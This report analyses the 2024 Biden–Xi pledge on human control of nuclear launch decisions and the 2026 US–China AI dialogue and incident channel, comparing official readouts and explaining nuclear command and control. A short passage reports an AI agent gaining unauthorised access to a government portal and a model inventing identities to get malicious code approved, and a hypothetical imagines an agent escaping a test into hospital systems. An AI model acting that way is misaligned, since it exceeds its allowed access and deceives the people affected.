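# The 2024 Biden–Xi pledge on nuclear decisions and the 2026 Trump–Xi understanding on military AI

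## Background on leaders' statements, nuclear command and military AI

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons (the Lima affirmation). On 19 November 2026, Xi met Biden's successor, Donald Trump, in Shenzhen. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that the two leaders had agreed not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions (the Shenzhen understanding). Both statements rest on the idea that a person should decide whether a machine's output leads to the use of force.

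The 2024 Lima affirmation covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published it the same day. The 2026 Shenzhen understanding covers all major military action, but its known wording comes from a cabinet member's interview. To judge what either is worth, readers need to know something about how governments record what their leaders agree and how a nuclear order comes about.

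### How leaders' meetings produce commitments

A signed treaty is the most formal agreement two leaders can make. Negotiators settle a single text, both governments sign it, and each completes its own approval process before the treaty takes effect. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, also required the two countries to exchange data about those forces. According to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a yearbook chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the treaty expired without a replacement in February 2026, which also ended this source of official data. The United States and China have no nuclear treaty of this kind. They last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined to continue, citing US arms transfers to Taiwan, according to Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S.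 to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

A joint statement is also a single text that every party has approved, but it is usually a political commitment, a promise that the states do not intend to be legally binding. Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin issued one, the Declaration toward Peace, in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. It repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a line that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed in 1985. Because the statement was joint, nobody can later dispute that all three leaders accepted those words. But agreed wording can contain very little. Arms Control Today found no steps in the declaration toward limiting arsenals or managing nuclear risks, beyond the launch of a dialogue.

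The May 2026 summit between Washington and Beijing produced no joint statement, which CSIS's *A Summit of Equals*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, described as the norm in recent years. Each government instead publishes a readout, a summary of the meeting that includes what suits it and that the other side need not approve. After the May summit, the White House mentioned Chinese investment in the United States, the Strait of Hormuz and Iran's nuclear programme, and the Chinese government left out all three. Semafor's *US, China readouts tell two opposing stories* reported that Beijing's summary carried a stark warning over Taiwan that Washington's omitted. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* noted that a White House fact sheet mentioned rare earths and that China's main readout did not.

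Governments also use readouts to send messages. Brookings' *Unpacking the Chinese readouts of Blinken's meetings in Beijing*, on an earlier visit by the then US secretary of state, observed that Chinese officials use them to convey positions and expectations to Washington and the rest of the world. A sentence in one government's readout is therefore decent evidence of what that government wants on the record, but weaker evidence of what the other accepted. The evidence of a real agreement is much stronger if both governments publish the point. The Lima affirmation has this stronger support because it appears in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), and the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary echoed it.

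An official's remark is the least formal record. The other side need not see it beforehand, and a speaker answering questions may compress or overstate. After the Lima meeting, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the leaders had agreed on human control and that the readout would reflect it. His remark is easy to check by comparing the White House transcript, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), with the sentence in the published readout. The account of Shenzhen relies far more heavily on Bessent's remark alone, which he made to the business channel CNBC. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports it as one official's account of what the two presidents had settled.

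### The two arsenals and the path to a launch

The United States has a much larger nuclear force than China. Kristensen and Korda estimate that in January 2026 the United States had about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile, or 5,042 counting retired ones awaiting dismantlement, while China had about 620. They estimate that about 1,770 US warheads were on missiles or at bases with operational forces, compared with perhaps 34 Chinese warheads, though they call the Chinese figure considerably uncertain. China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), but even if it passed 1,000 warheads by 2030, it would have only about a quarter of the current US stockpile.

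Human control depends at least as much on the time available as on the number of warheads. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to reach its target. A government that wants to fire before the incoming warheads land has to get from the first alarm to its own launch order within that time. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and systems used to warn of attack and to decide on, authorise and transmit a nuclear order. The process has six steps, and AI could in principle be used in any of them.

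| Step | What happens | Where AI could enter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Satellites and radars pick up a possible launch | Sifting sensor data for signs of an attack |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether the signal is real and how large the attack is | Classifying the signal, or estimating the odds of a false alarm |
| Advice | Commanders brief the leader on options | Predicting the enemy's next move, or ranking targets and responses |
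| Decision | The leader chooses whether to use nuclear weapons | Making the choice in the leader's place |
| Authorisation | The command system turns the choice into an order that crews can recognise as genuine | Checking the order, or issuing it |
| Transmission | Communications networks carry the order to launch crews | Routing messages around damaged links |

Real systems are more complicated than this, and the two governments define the term differently. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that the Chinese usage refers mainly to software for technical command systems. The US definition covers a whole infrastructure for situational awareness, planning, decision making and directing forces.

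Kristensen and Korda relay a 2025 US Defense Department assessment that Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can then probably confirm the detection. Russia and the United States already require two independent methods of detection before they authorise retaliation, because a single sensor can be wrong. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated early-warning system, Oko, malfunctioned and showed incoming US missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. The decision to launch belonged to people far above him, but what they were told depended on his assessment.

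AI might help at this stage because it can work through sensor data much faster than people can, which could give a leader more minutes to think. Su and colleagues raise several concerns. The software may report an attack that is not happening or miss one that is. Developers have little real data to train it on because there have been so few nuclear crises. An adversary could also corrupt the training data, and operators might not notice the effects because the system's reasoning is opaque to them. The evidence is more direct for the advice step, which involves large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Multiple studies and war games have observed that these models can contribute to escalation or nuclear use, as well as speed up decisions.

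In the United States, only the president can decide to use nuclear weapons. China has published far less about its arrangements, so most accounts of them are reconstructions. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026) takes one such account from a report for the US-based China Aerospace Studies Institute. It places nuclear authority with the Central Military Commission, the body that commands China's armed forces. In a nuclear campaign, the commission's orders would most likely go straight to the launch units, bypassing the joint command that would run a conventional campaign. That saves time, and presumably also leaves fewer people who could question an order.

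Every nuclear-armed state keeps its nuclear command systems secret, so it is hard to establish how much they already rely on AI. Kristensen and Korda write that AI clearly contributes to many of these systems, and that analysts assume its main role is in support work such as predicting maintenance needs, running training simulators and routine monitoring. Analysts also assume that AI has no role in launch authority, targeting or crisis advice.

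### Decision support, autonomous weapons and "the loop"

Outside nuclear command, military AI has two different uses, decision support and autonomous weapons. Decision-support software analyses, predicts or recommends while a person formally decides. A current example is the Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir. Wang (2026) reported in *Could military AI use be on the agenda* that the US military used it in the US war with Iran to gather and analyse data from many sources and to recommend possible operations. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An example would be a drone that its crew launches towards a stretch of coast, where it searches for radar transmitters and dives on whichever one it finds.

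A nuclear weapon can also operate autonomously after a person has decided to use it. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed, according to SIPRI (2025). That does not establish whether it would choose its own target. A vehicle that steers itself to a place its commanders picked is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here.

Decision support can be dangerous even when a person signs off at the end. SIPRI warns that an opaque recommendation can bias a decision-maker towards acting, and that faster systems can push commanders into faster and worse judgements. People also tend to trust a machine's output too readily, which researchers call automation bias. The danger can also spread from conventional to nuclear war. The United States uses the same early-warning satellites to detect nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, so a cyberattack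 on those satellites during a conventional war could look to Washington like the start of a nuclear one.

Officials and researchers usually describe the person's role by reference to a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the system waits until a person approves the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in to stop it. Having a human on the loop offers less protection the faster the system acts, since a supervisor with two seconds to object has little chance of stopping it. Having a human in the loop also guarantees less than it seems to, since a person can approve a recommendation without any means of checking it.

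The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy, promised to keep a person in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to start or end nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warning and advice that precede the decision. Saalman points out that the United States refers to human control for nuclear weapons but only to "human judgement" over the use of force with conventional ones, a distinction that becomes awkward when the same missile or aircraft can carry either. China's definition of human control remains unclear. Su and colleagues found that states broadly agree that humans should keep control of nuclear decisions but have not defined which actions that covers.

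Here, human control means that a person makes the decision and can refuse or stop the action. Human involvement means only that a person plays some part, however small, in the decision.

### What the Trump administration means by "super intelligence"

In the key sentence on Shenzhen, Bessent used the term "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that in the industry, superintelligence typically refers to a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities. Reading "SI" in that sense would be misleading, because Trump uses the term for AI as a whole. "It's not artificial, it's super," the president said in December 2026.

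The usage has been official since 29 September 2026, when Trump signed the executive order that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented as the start of "The Era of Super Intelligence". The order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in correspondence, reports, websites and policy documents, although some agencies still use the old term. The law did not change. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for privacy and AI governance professionals, notes that the order uses the existing statutory definition of AI, so the new name covers the same systems as the old one. These are machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a federal definition of super intelligence, so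 the two terms may come to mean different things.

If Bessent used the word in the industry's sense, he was describing a limit on machines that nobody has yet built. The administration's meaning is broad enough to include ordinary software such as Maven, which the US military has already used in a war.

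## The Lima affirmation of November 2024 on nuclear weapons

The United States had promised to keep people in charge of nuclear decisions well before Biden met Xi in Lima, both in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review and jointly with France and the United Kingdom. China had made no such promise, and American officials spent more than a year trying to get a matching one. Two months before Lima, they still did not have it.

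### The allied pledge and the Woodside summit

The three allies pledged to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In February 2023 the US State Department sought wider support for this by including a version of the pledge in its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding text that other governments could endorse. Forty-five had done so by November 2023, but by then the department had removed the nuclear passage so that it would not become "a stumbling block". Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, explained that many governments had welcomed the passage but that the subject needed much more discussion. China did not endorse the declaration even without it, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’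 talks with China* (2023). Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, a legal analysis, took the deletion as a sign that other states were cautious too, though it is unclear which ones.

When Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, they made no pledge to ban AI in autonomous weapons or in the control of nuclear warheads. A few days earlier, the South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, had reported that they were about to do so. Biden announced that experts from the two countries would discuss AI risk and safety, but he did not mention nuclear weapons as part of those discussions. The New York Times, as quoted by Lawfare, reported that the leaders set up no formal talks on AI in nuclear command. Instead, Sullivan would keep talking with Wang Yi, China's top diplomat.

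Lawfare attributes China's reluctance to agree to something so modest to mutual distrust and to how little the two governments had discussed military AI before. It also suggests that the existing American promise may have made a joint one harder to get, because Washington would have conceded nothing new and Beijing would have had little to show for agreeing. Psychologists call the tendency to think less of an offer because an adversary made it "reactive devaluation". All this is conjecture about Chinese motives, but Sullivan later described something similar from the American side. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a newspaper report, he said that Chinese officials naturally view any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

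### Arms control stalls and AI talks begin

China dropped the arms control talks after November 2023, citing Taiwan. The talks had been awkward for Beijing anyway, because Washington wanted to discuss the growth of China's arsenal. The US Defense Department expected at the time that the arsenal would grow from 500 operational warheads to 1,000 by 2030, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*.

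Kurt Campbell, the US deputy secretary of state, said in June 2024 that China had been reluctant to have any discussion implying it might limit its nuclear build-up, but that it might be willing to talk about other nuclear matters, including AI (Washington Times, 2024). This helps explain why China later agreed to the Lima affirmation. A statement about human control doesn't limit the number of warheads or require China to disclose how many it has, so China could accept it without conceding anything on the issue it most wanted to avoid.

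On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, called the American commitment to human control "an extremely important norm of responsible behavior". The United States was by then urging China and Russia to match it. Twelve days later US and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first talks on AI. The day before the talks, a US spokesperson declined to confirm that nuclear command and control would be a priority.

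Tarun Chhabra of the US National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, with colleagues from the Commerce Department. The Chinese delegation came from the foreign ministry, the ministries for science and industry, the economic planning and internet regulators, and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The White House (2024) list of participants includes no defence ministry or military body from either side, which is strange for a group settling a question of nuclear command.

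The two delegations also wanted to discuss different things. The Chinese foreign ministry called the exchange "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). But four people who attended recalled in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* that the Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China. But US officials had stressed beforehand that Washington's policies were not up for negotiation, as TechCentral's *US, China to discuss AI risks amid nuclear war fears* (2024) reported.

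In June Chhabra said that China did not share the American position that autonomous systems should be kept away from "any decision to launch a nuclear weapon". The Washington Times added that Chinese officials had rejected such limits in Geneva, but that detail is the newspaper's paraphrase and does not appear in its quotations from Chhabra.

Outside observers judged the Geneva talks more favourably than the participants did. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing called them "a cautious but meaningful step". In *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks*, a commentary from a Singapore research institute, Harjani (2024) thought the meeting set a precedent even though it was not designed to produce results, and proposed human control over nuclear weapons as a subject for the next round.

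China had another chance to accept the principle in September 2024, at a summit in Seoul on military AI. About 60 of the roughly 100 countries present adopted a non-binding "Blueprint for Action". Like the allied pledge, it called for "human control and involvement" in all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons. Fortune (2024) reported that China attended but did not sign. The organisers had not invited Russia after its invasion of Ukraine, according to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*.

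### The unofficial channel

While officials were making little headway, American and Chinese specialists had already agreed on the idea in "track two" talks, where participants do not speak for their governments. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy had been holding these talks on AI and national security since October 2019. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, later led the American delegation. At a January 2025 webinar, the Brookings Institution's *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), Kahl said that the participants had found common ground on keeping humans in control of launch decisions, and that Biden and Xi had endorsed this aim in Lima.

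According to participants, Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote short crisis scenarios for them to discuss, and one of the first sets dealt with AI and nuclear use. She was careful not to reveal whether the country suffering the accident was China or the United States, so that neither team had to defend itself. When the groups met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same teams. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity specialist who took part, remembered almost everyone insisting on a human in the loop.

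The two teams also compiled a glossary of AI terms, published in August 2024. Dong Ting of Tsinghua said that when the teams discussed "meaningful human control", they wanted to learn how their different technical traditions and security cultures shaped what each side meant by it, not simply to find a shared definition. Specialists who had spent years on the phrase had found it easier to agree on the principle than on its exact meaning, which suggests how the leaders could later affirm human control without defining it.

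It is unclear how much the dialogue contributed to the Lima affirmation. Kahl had helped run it and naturally wanted to show that it had mattered, and nobody in the webinar described how the sentence passed from the experts to the negotiators. At the least, some well-connected Chinese specialists had already examined the idea and found it acceptable.

### The American and Chinese texts

The AI paragraph in the White House readout of 16 November 2024 has three sentences. In the first, Biden and Xi agreed on the need to deal with AI's risks, make the technology safer, work together internationally and "promote AI for good for all". The second is the Lima affirmation, in which they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the third, on military AI in general, they "stressed the need to consider carefully the potential risks" and to "develop AI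 technology in the military field in a prudent and responsible manner".

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published two accounts in English on 17 November. The main readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), is time-stamped 8:28. A supplementary account by the ministry's spokesperson, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), followed at 12:04. Both include the nuclear sentence, but much of what surrounds it in the American text appears only in the spokesperson's account.

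| Clause | White House readout | Main readout, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Spokesperson's overview, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Talks so far | "candid and constructive dialogue on AI" | Same | Same |
| AI risk | "address the risks of AI systems" | Absent | "deal with risks of AI systems" |
| AI safety | "improve AI safety" | Absent | "make AI safer" |
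| Cooperation | Improve it | "enhance" it | "enhance" it |
| Nuclear weapons | "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over the decision to use them | Same, with "stressed" for "affirmed" | Same as the White House |
| Military AI | Develop it in a "prudent and responsible manner" | Absent | Adopt a "prudent and responsible attitude" when developing it |

The omissions from the main readout fit what Chinese officials had been saying. In Geneva they had found American talk of AI risk abstract. Tong Zhao, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, had told Breaking Defense a year earlier that China often resisted endorsing "responsible" military practices because it considered the word politically charged and without objective meaning. But the overview from Beijing's spokesperson does list the omitted points among the "common understandings" the presidents had reached, and it uses the word "responsible".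 Beijing gave these points less prominence than the nuclear sentence, which appears in every version.

The Chinese-language text has the same gaps as the main English readout. In Han and Yang's report for the state news agency Xinhua, the nuclear point is the last clause of a sentence about AI: 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定, or roughly "should maintain human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons". Taken alone, the Chinese could also mean that the two countries should uphold a decision to have humans control the use of nuclear weapons. The ministry's English version matches the first reading, and humans stay in control under both. The Chinese sentence also uses the word "governance" to describe the earlier AI talks, which the English versions do not.

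None of these nuclear clauses mentions AI. The connection comes from the surrounding paragraph, and news reports quickly made it explicit. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) refers to "human control, instead of AI, over the decision", and Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) uses similar wording. Some later accounts described a broader agreement. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* says the two countries agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which would also cover warning, advice and communications, whereas the official texts mention only the decision to use the weapons.

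### What Sullivan told reporters

Reporters pressed Sullivan on what the agreement amounted to when he briefed them in Lima after the meeting, according to the White House transcript. Sullivan said it was the first time the United States and China had made this statement. When one reporter asked how imminent the threat was, he replied that there was no imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI. He saw a longer-term danger if two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything" in either field. He said the two countries should begin with "basic principles" and described human control as a straightforward one.

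Another reporter brought up Seoul and asked whether and how China's position had changed. Sullivan would not speak for Beijing. When asked again, he said, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today." His answer confirms a change within the year but does not explain it. China may have found the Lima wording easier to accept because it was narrower. The Seoul text covered all actions concerning nuclear use and called for human "involvement" as well as control, while the Lima sentence covers only human control of a single decision. Or China may have been more willing to agree with a departing president in a bilateral meeting than at a summit of 100 countries.

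Sullivan also described the pledge as nuclear risk reduction, meaning measures to avoid mistakes and miscalculation. He distinguished this from arms control, which concerns how many weapons a country has and where it puts them. He did not predict further risk reduction steps, saying they would depend on China. They would also depend on Trump, who was to take office two months later. When asked, Sullivan said the incoming administration had given no assurance that it would carry out the AI agreement.

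### Whether the pledge cost anything

One complaint about the Lima affirmation is that it ruled out something neither government meant to do. Some analysts had said beforehand that such a promise would be easy. Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official, told Breaking Defense in November 2023 that it looked like "the lowest-hanging fruit", since nobody wants AI-controlled nuclear weapons and "even the craziest dictator can probably agree". Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said before the Geneva talks that strict human control over nuclear weapons "seems a low bar to clear" (Keaten, 2024, *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*). He was not dismissing the idea, and pointed out that China's military had not made the pledge that the United States had.

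The complaint is correct about the United States, because the Lima affirmation added nothing to its existing obligations. The United States had already made a promise that covered the actions that inform and carry out a nuclear decision, as well as the decision itself. In October 2024 the Biden administration had also issued a national security memorandum that explicitly prohibited using AI to get around existing procedures for launching nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*.

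China's case is harder to judge because so little is public. There is no sign that it planned to automate launch decisions. A US Defense Intelligence Agency report on rival nuclear forces, issued weeks before Lima, did not mention AI in its pages on the Chinese deterrent, according to a commentary for CEPA, another Washington think tank. That is weak evidence about a secretive military, but it is consistent with Sullivan's remark that nobody was about to hand over control to AI. The pledge probably did not change how China runs its nuclear forces.

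However, Beijing's slowness to agree to the sentence suggests that it was a real concession. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) rejects the complaint that the pledge was "low-hanging fruit", replying that no agreement with the Chinese government is easy, least of all on security. He says the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China had to accept some visible distance from its partner. Sullivan negotiated the pledge and has good reason to present it as an achievement, but the public record supports his claim that it was hard to get. Chhabra had said that China disagreed with the American position, and China had declined to sign in Seoul.

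Sullivan's claim of a "first" therefore matters mainly on the Chinese side. Analysts at the US Institute of Peace and Connecticut Public's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) both described the affirmation as China's first such statement. Experts told GZERO Media that China had earlier signalled at the United Nations that powerful weapons should stay under human control, but had avoided a direct official statement about nuclear weapons. After Lima, other governments could quote Xi's own position to Chinese officials, which they could not have done in Seoul.

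The other half of the defence, that Lima gave the two countries something to build on, is weaker. VOV World (2024), a Vietnamese broadcaster, reported at the time that it was unclear whether further talks would follow. Sullivan later called the pledge "a breaking of the seal" and said he had urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but they did not seem particularly interested. Washington's interest revived only in the spring of 2026. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* attributes that to alarm in both capitals over Mythos, a powerful new model from the US company Anthropic, rather than to anything agreed in Lima. The pledge did have some use as a precedent. Two industry sources told the newspaper that insiders were advising the administration to seek narrow deals with China on particular risks, like the one on nuclear weapons, rather than a single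 sweeping agreement.

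## The AI agreements at the Beijing and Washington summits of 2026

Renewed American interest led to its first public result in May 2026, when Trump visited Xi in Beijing and the two agreed that their governments would talk about AI. When Xi came to Washington in September, they named the talks and agreed to set up a line for reporting serious AI incidents (the incident channel). What the two governments published about these AI agreements does not mention weapons.

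### A dialogue announced in Beijing

Bessent disclosed the dialogue before either government had put it in writing. He described it on CNBC on 14 May, during the summit, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Greek outlet To Vima. The article described the plan as an agreement to talk about AI safety protocols. China confirmed the dialogue five days later, when the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was asked about it at a daily briefing. He said that the two heads of state had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed on a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*, in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, noted that Guo was confirming what Bessent had already said.

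The White House appears to have issued no matching written announcement at the time. It published a fact sheet on 17 May, but its title referred to "historic deals" for American workers, farmers and industry, and it opened with a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The American record of the May agreement therefore seems to rest on a television interview, much like that of the Shenzhen understanding. Bessent's May account, at least, was accurate, because Beijing backed it within a week.

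Guo said little about what the dialogue would cover beyond promoting AI development and improving its governance. Stanford's DigiChina project summed up the view of specialists in its forum, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, as one of "uncertain promise" for the new channels. But resuming official talks was itself a change. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that the two governments had held no official AI dialogue since Geneva in May 2024 and, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), called the gap remarkable given how fast the technology was moving.

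Pete Hegseth became the first US defence secretary to accompany a president to China, and China's defence minister, Dong Jun, attended the summit's bilateral meetings. The two talked at the state banquet but do not seem to have met separately. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* suggested that this was because Washington has long avoided treating China's defence minister as the right counterpart for its own. In its readout, Beijing did call for better use of communication channels, including those between the two militaries, and this request led to a separate agreement in September.

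### Trade officials take charge of the talks

Diplomats and national security staff conducted the 2024 Geneva talks on AI, but in 2026 the subject passed to the officials who handle tariffs. On 20 September, He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier responsible for economic relations with the United States, met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. They mainly discussed trade, but Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported in its final sentence that they had also discussed AI.

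Four days later China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Geneva talks had come earlier, outside that mechanism. The ministry's fuller statement, carried by CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话；第八轮经贸磋商达成了多项共识*, named He and Bessent as the two men in charge. Their role helps explain why Bessent, the treasury secretary, later told the public what the presidents had agreed about military AI, rather than Hegseth or the secretary of state.

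Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American side arrived in New York with a proposal for an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. The day after the talks, Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had agreed to open a hotline, or "incident line", for AI safety incidents. He also expected senior officials to meet again in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks and how to communicate about them, according to Phoenix TV's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026).

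Two recent cases had given both governments some idea of what such an incident might look like. In June an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) listed both among the causes of public concern before the summit. In its account, neither case involved a weapon or a military system.

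### Xi on human control, Trump on guardrails

Until shortly before the summit, each government had treated calls for restraint as a trick to help the other. Trump dismissed fears that AI could threaten human existence as a "sick conspiracy" to give China the advantage. Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of "fearmongering" to help the United States. Amodei had argued that stricter regulation of the most advanced AI would require the two countries to cooperate, though he also wanted to stop China from becoming the dominant AI power.

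At the White House on 24 September, Xi was more willing than Trump to talk about limits on AI. He said the two countries had the capability and responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control". Earlier that day, Trump had posted on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took to mean that he still opposed guardrails. The report described the meeting as the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

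Trump resisted new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to a later account in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But he told Xi that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep up their dialogue and cooperate more, according to *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The guardrails he had in mind were limits on developing AI. A president could reject those and still agree that soldiers should stay in charge of its use, so his reluctance in September does not contradict what Bessent reported in November.

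Xi's remark sounds like the Lima affirmation, but he was talking about control over a whole technology, not a single decision, and he raised it alongside the misuse of AI and the need to put people first. He also used a different verb. The Chinese account of Lima uses 控制, the ordinary word for "control", while Sputnik quotes him in Washington using 管控, which leans towards management and regulation. It would be a stretch to read his remark as a promise about how Chinese forces would fight. Neither government included it in the AI paragraph that it published afterwards, so it remained Xi's own statement.

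### The September texts side by side

The White House released its fact sheet late on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese government followed on Saturday with a list of outcomes. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the list in full, and AI is the seventh of the eight items. The AI sentences in the two documents match so closely that officials must have worked from a shared draft.

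| Point | White House fact sheet | Chinese government's list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment of" it |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | Same, with "AI" for "SI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
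| Incident channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Same, with "AI" for "SI" |
| Name of the technology | The two leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence" | Absent |

Both governments published their agreement to the dialogue and the channel, so neither can easily deny it. But the wording doesn't commit either country to much, since the dialogue is for exchanging views and the governments have only agreed to establish the channel.

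The dates could have caused confusion. A meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese. Sputnik rendered the American phrase in Chinese as "before November", which would rule out the month Beijing had announced. Both governments used the phrase "next exchange", which implies that they counted the New York talks as the first round.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) also reported the White House's claim, shown in the last row of the table, that the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence". China's list contains no such agreement and uses "AI" throughout. Perhaps Xi did not object when Trump explained the new name, and the White House reported that as agreement. The name hardly matters, but the administration credited Xi with an agreement that his own government neither listed nor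 followed in its wording. Bessent's disclosure in May had proved more reliable, so the administration's record of reporting Xi's agreement on AI was mixed by the time of Shenzhen.

### What the incident channel leaves open

The incident channel has so far fallen short of the Cold War "red telephone", the direct line between Washington and Moscow to which some commentators compared it. Berkowitz noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Stan observed that the White House fact sheet did not define an incident. In mid-November the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

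If a Chinese company's AI agent escaped a test and got into an American hospital's computers, the published sentence wouldn't settle whether Beijing had to report it, how quickly, or whether it had to name the company. It also doesn't settle whether Washington could use the channel to ask about an attack it only suspected. Until officials write rules, each government could answer these questions as it liked.

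Bessent has described the channel as a way for either side to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving "its models". That suggests he was thinking mainly of advanced general-purpose systems like those AI companies build. The American proposal in New York was wider in one respect, since a national security threat could come from a military system as well as a commercial one. But neither government has said publicly that the channel covers weapons or the software that armed forces use to choose targets.

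The Americans also wanted to limit the scope of any cooperation. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the summit that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He rejected any attempt to build "a globalist scheme of control" for AI. That policy still allows a narrow deal between two governments, but makes a formal body to oversee it less likely.

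### A separate line between the militaries

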